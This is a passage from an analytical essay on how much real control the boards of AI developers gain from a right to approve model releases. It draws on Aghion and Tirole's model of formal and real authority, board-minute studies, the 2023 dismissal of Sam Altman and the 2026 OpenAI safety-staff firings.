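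Yehonatan Shiman was more sceptical in *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*, a September 2026 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Shiman noted that a Caremark claim against a public company's directors had reached trial in July 2025, perhaps for the first time, when Meta's stockholders sought $8 billion in a case about users' privacy. The parties settled on the second day. Nearly three decades after Caremark, the courts had still said little about what stockholders must prove at such a trial.

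The 2026 Boeing ruling suggests that oversight claims against directors will remain difficult. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) concluded that bad faith remains hard to plead even after a major accident. A developer's directors therefore have little legal reason to refuse a release right. If they accept one, they need to read what managers send them and record a response.

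## When does a formal right give the board real control?

A release right gives directors real control only if they know enough to disagree with managers and can get the company to carry out their decision. Directors who cannot judge a model mostly accept what managers propose. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days.

### The right to decide and control over decisions

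The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who proposes projects. A board and its managers are one of their examples. Applied to releases, the model works as follows:

1. Managers study the possible releases. With probability *e* they learn what each would bring. Otherwise they learn nothing and propose nothing.
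2. The directors make their own study and learn enough to judge for themselves with probability *E*.
3. If the directors are informed, they choose the option they prefer, whatever managers proposed.
4. If they are not, they accept managers' proposal, because an option they picked blindly would probably be worse.

The board therefore decides with probability *E*, and managers in effect decide with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. In the remaining cases, neither the board nor the managers know enough, so nothing goes ahead.

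Accepting a proposal blindly can make sense if the two sides usually want the same thing. In a simple version of the model, they prefer the same option with probability α. The company then ends up with the board's preferred option with probability *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α.

Suppose *E* is 20%, *e* is 90% and α is 80%. The board decides in 20% of cases and managers decide in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). About 78% of the time, the board gets the option it would have chosen, mostly because managers wanted it too.

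Directors study harder when more is at stake, when they trust managers less, and when they expect managers to know less. They also learn more when studying is easier, so a committee with its own technical staff should have a higher *E* than one without. Adding directors raises *E* less reliably, because each may leave the reading to the others.

Managers put less work into proposals that the board is likely to overrule, so closer scrutiny can reduce their effort. The table uses invented numbers and keeps α at 80%.

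| | Board informed (*E*) | Managers informed (*e*) | Managers decide | Nothing goes ahead | Board gets its preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light scrutiny | 20% | 90% | 72% | 8% | 78% |
| Closer scrutiny, same effort by managers | 50% | 90% | 45% | 5% | 86% |
| Closer scrutiny, less effort | 50% | 70% | 35% | 15% | 78% |
| Closer scrutiny, much less effort | 50% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 74% |

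If managers' effort falls to 70%, the directors gain nothing from their extra work, and if it falls to 60%, they end up worse off than under light scrutiny.

This is probably a smaller problem for safety reviews than for business strategy. Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's job is to find good projects. They contrast this with situations where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, and where more checking makes the agent behave better. Running the required safety tests fits the second description. A board that checks the tests should therefore get better tests, but if it also redesigns every product, it may get fewer good ideas.

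The model also assumes that managers' favourite option never does the board serious harm, which is a poor assumption for a dangerous release. A footnote in the paper covers the case where one option would be harmful and managers can prove which one it is. Uninformed directors can then refuse everything until managers rule out the harmful option. An approval right is therefore useful even to directors who cannot judge an AI model themselves, as long as they insist on verifiable evidence. It is much less useful if managers can offer only their opinion that the AI model is safe.

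Managers also choose how much to tell the board. In the model, they inform the directors when they expect to like the resulting decision, and keep quiet when they expect to be overruled. The board would then hear least about the releases it is most likely to oppose, which is a good reason to specify in advance the documents managers must provide.

### Who sets the agenda

Even well-informed directors can lose control if managers decide what the board votes on. Suppose a board values a launch limited to vetted users at 10 units, an unrestricted launch at 4 and no launch at 0. Managers want the unrestricted launch and propose only that. If the directors can only vote yes or no, they will approve it, because 4 is better than 0. The power to amend the proposal would let them get the limited launch instead. OpenAI's committee has this power because it can require safeguards.

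Managers can also decide whether to bring the board a proposal or tell it about a decision they have already made. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, describe a company that lost a major strategic partner and needed another. The chief executive kept the board informed about the negotiations, but he chose the new partner himself and told the directors afterwards. The directors voted on the legal papers two meetings later. An AI developer's board could be in the same position if managers promised a model to a customer before asking the board to approve the supply contract.

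### How often boards refuse

Researchers can rarely observe board meetings, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) obtained minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered one year for each company between 2007 and 2009 and recorded what everyone said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv classified 2,459 items by hand, noting whether each was a decision or an update and whether the board followed the chief executive.

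| What the boards did | How often |
|---|---|
| Refused a proposal completely or partly | 2.5% of decisions |
| Refused a proposal on a business issue completely or partly | 1% of decisions on such issues |
| Chose between two or more options | 1% of decisions |
| Asked for more information or an update | 8% of items |
| Took an initiative of their own | 8.1% of items |
| Did at least one of these: refused, asked for more or took an initiative | 63% of meetings |

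The boards rejected only 0.9% of proposals outright. They refused 4.5% of proposals on pay and staffing, but a smaller share of those on business issues, which are the closest match to a product launch.

The exact figures may not apply to an AI developer, because ministers appointed the directors of these companies and the minutes do not cover private conversations. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that earlier interview studies of large listed companies also found that directors avoid confronting the chief executive. A board that refused one release in 40 would not be unusually passive.

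A low refusal rate can mean that directors approve whatever they receive, or that managers drop proposals they expect the board to reject. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts refusals has to correct for this self-censorship. The correction can be large. Suppose that two boards each receive 1,000 proposals and refuse 25:

- At one company, managers submit everything, including 250 bad proposals. The board catches 25 of them and approves 225.
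- At the other, managers have already dropped most of their bad ideas and submit only 30. The board catches 25 of them and approves five.

Both boards have a refusal rate of 2.5%, although one approves 45 times as many bad proposals as the other.

The Israeli minutes contain some evidence of boards exerting influence without votes. Four of the companies replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, in the year studied. Boards forced at least two of those departures, which could have looked voluntary from outside. In one case, directors told the chief executive several times that he was not the right person. He found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

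Boards can also give way before the vote. Two of the boards wanted large cuts to the annual budget. One made its chief executive write a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that the board's interference was close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the directors approved the budget they had just criticised. This would appear in the minutes as agreement. A chief executive could respond the same way to a board's doubts about a launch.

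### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

A board's strongest general power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board used it on November 17, 2023, when four of its six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). But by November 21, 2023, OpenAI had decided to rehire Altman.

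The directors had formal authority but much weaker evidence than they thought. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He testified in 2025 that most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had not checked several claims with the other people involved, including one about whether Altman had opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the joint safety board. Sutskever had thought he knew the answer, but later realised his knowledge was secondhand.

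The memo may still have been right. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's 2026 testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive. But directors who had interviewed the witnesses themselves could have defended their decision better when others challenged it.

The directors who dismissed Altman prepared in secret because they did not trust him. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear". The fear was reasonable, but the secrecy left everyone outside the board unprepared for the decision.

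WilmerHale found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders or holding a full inquiry. According to Good Morning America, they had expected to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that they would destabilise it. WilmerHale's view that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" deserves some caution, because the firm worked for the board that replaced these directors and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The firm's criticism of the process is easier to accept, because Sutskever also called it rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

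The directors then lost the support of the employees, which they needed. They said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid, but gave no examples. McCauley testified that directors heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an "evil coup". Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and offered them jobs. Because the board had not explained its decision in detail, the employees had little reason to take its side.

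OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it could be consistent with the mission, though Sutskever disagreed with her at the time. A nonprofit's directors are entitled to take Toner's position, but OpenAI's directors could not carry on the mission without staff.

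Dismissing Altman also weakened the board's ability to oversee later releases. Three directors who focused on safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024), and D'Angelo was the only one left of the four who had voted for the dismissal.

### What this implies for narrower rights

Holding back a release should be much easier for a board than replacing a chief executive. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, they needed hundreds of employees to keep working under someone else. A board can stop a launch as long as a few engineers keep access to the model closed. Hardly anyone is likely to resign over a two-week delay, and investors would lose little money from it.

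The chief executive may treat a refusal as a vote of no confidence, as the Israeli executive did over his budget. Suppose that blocking a release would prevent 10 units of expected harm but has a 10% chance of starting a crisis that would do the company 200 units of harm. The expected harm from the crisis is 20 units, so directors who take it into account will let the release go ahead. A two-week delay might prevent only 6 units of harm, but if it has only a 1% chance of starting the crisis, it is worthwhile because the expected harm from the crisis is just 2 units.

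A modest right that directors are willing to use can give them more control than a drastic one they are unwilling to use. But if directors hold back because they fear that using a right will cause a crisis, managers have a reason to exaggerate that risk. Exaggerating it is harder when the board sometimes postpones launches over ordinary test failures, because staff and investors learn that delays are normal.

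The directors also need their reasons ready before they refuse. This is easier in a release dispute, where they can point to a particular test or safeguard instead of a pattern of behaviour. They should check that evidence with the staff who produced it, because secondhand knowledge, as Sutskever learned, is "an invitation for further investigation".

### What reaches OpenAI's directors now

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about wording. According to Constantin, OpenAI and the Financial Times, which reported the closure, agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that these research leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

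This arrangement may bring more expertise to each assessment. But a committee that wants to know how several risks combine has to rely on Jain or question several people. Regular meetings with the research leaders would keep the directors from depending on her account alone.

Those meetings are useful only if staff speak freely. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 8 they published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor, continue working with outside evaluators, and set clear rules for that work.

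The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed them.

| | What the employees say | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in; talking to METR was his job | All three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information |
| Wang | She accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had asked the IT department to remove, and reported it within minutes | As above |
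| Balesni | He was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, and board members and senior executives knew | As above |

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI gave no specific examples. The employees have an interest in defending their conduct, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish.

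The committee could settle much of this, though outsiders cannot. If Wang's account is right, the IT department should have her requests, and the executive should have her message about the email. Directors could read the investigation file and interview all three former employees and the managers who dismissed them. They could also ask whether the rules on talking to METR were in writing at the time, since Korbak and his co-authors say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation.

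The effect on other employees matters to the board even if every dismissal was justified. Suppose five employees know about a serious flaw in a model and each has an independent 30% chance of telling a director. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5%, that falls to about 23%. OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell directors and evaluators.

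### Outside evaluators

Directors can get information from outside evaluators, whose salaries and promotions do not depend on the company's managers. Korbak and his co-authors note that Altman promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic had announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have employee-like access at the company.

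| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff; other evaluators have less access | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope |
| Control over publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions | The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

These arrangements should raise the board's chance of being informed, but the evaluators are inside the company with management's agreement. The evaluators also depend on employees like Korbak, who was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and may get less candid answers if such employees fear for their jobs.

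Redactions are a smaller problem for directors than for the public, because a company has little reason to hide its own confidential information from its board. A rule could require evaluators to send the committee their full report before the company redacts it.

Timing is harder to fix. METR published its detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August, so directors who relied on it had only days to consider what it meant for the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

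### When releases come every two weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the testing company Artificial Analysis. At that rate, about one model every 12 days, a committee that met once a quarter would have about seven new models to discuss each time. Outsiders cannot tell from this pace how closely the directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, followed the releases, but it shows how little time a board may have to consider each one.

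Aghion and Tirole's "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" predicts that urgency makes approval more automatic. A ten-day review uses up 5% of an AI model's competitive life if that life is 200 days, but 25% if a better model will replace it after 40. Directors who are mainly concerned with lost sales will therefore review short-lived products less, and may approve them without checking if they trust managers enough.

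This reasoning fails when the main concern is harm to outsiders. An attacker may need a hacking model for only one day, and downloadable weights remain available long after the company has replaced the model with a better one. A safety committee should not shorten its reviews just because the model will soon be obsolete.

Frequent releases also leave directors less time to review each one. A committee with 60 hours a quarter can give seven models less than nine hours each. If only two have significantly new abilities or reach a new group of users, it could spend 25 hours on each of those and two hours on each of the others. Someone outside the product teams would have to choose the two.

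The committee can also start its review before managers propose a release. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who get involved only once they receive the annual report usually have to accept it. If directors follow a model's test results during training, they need to examine only the latest results and any changes when managers ask to launch. They would also have time to request another test without delaying the launch.
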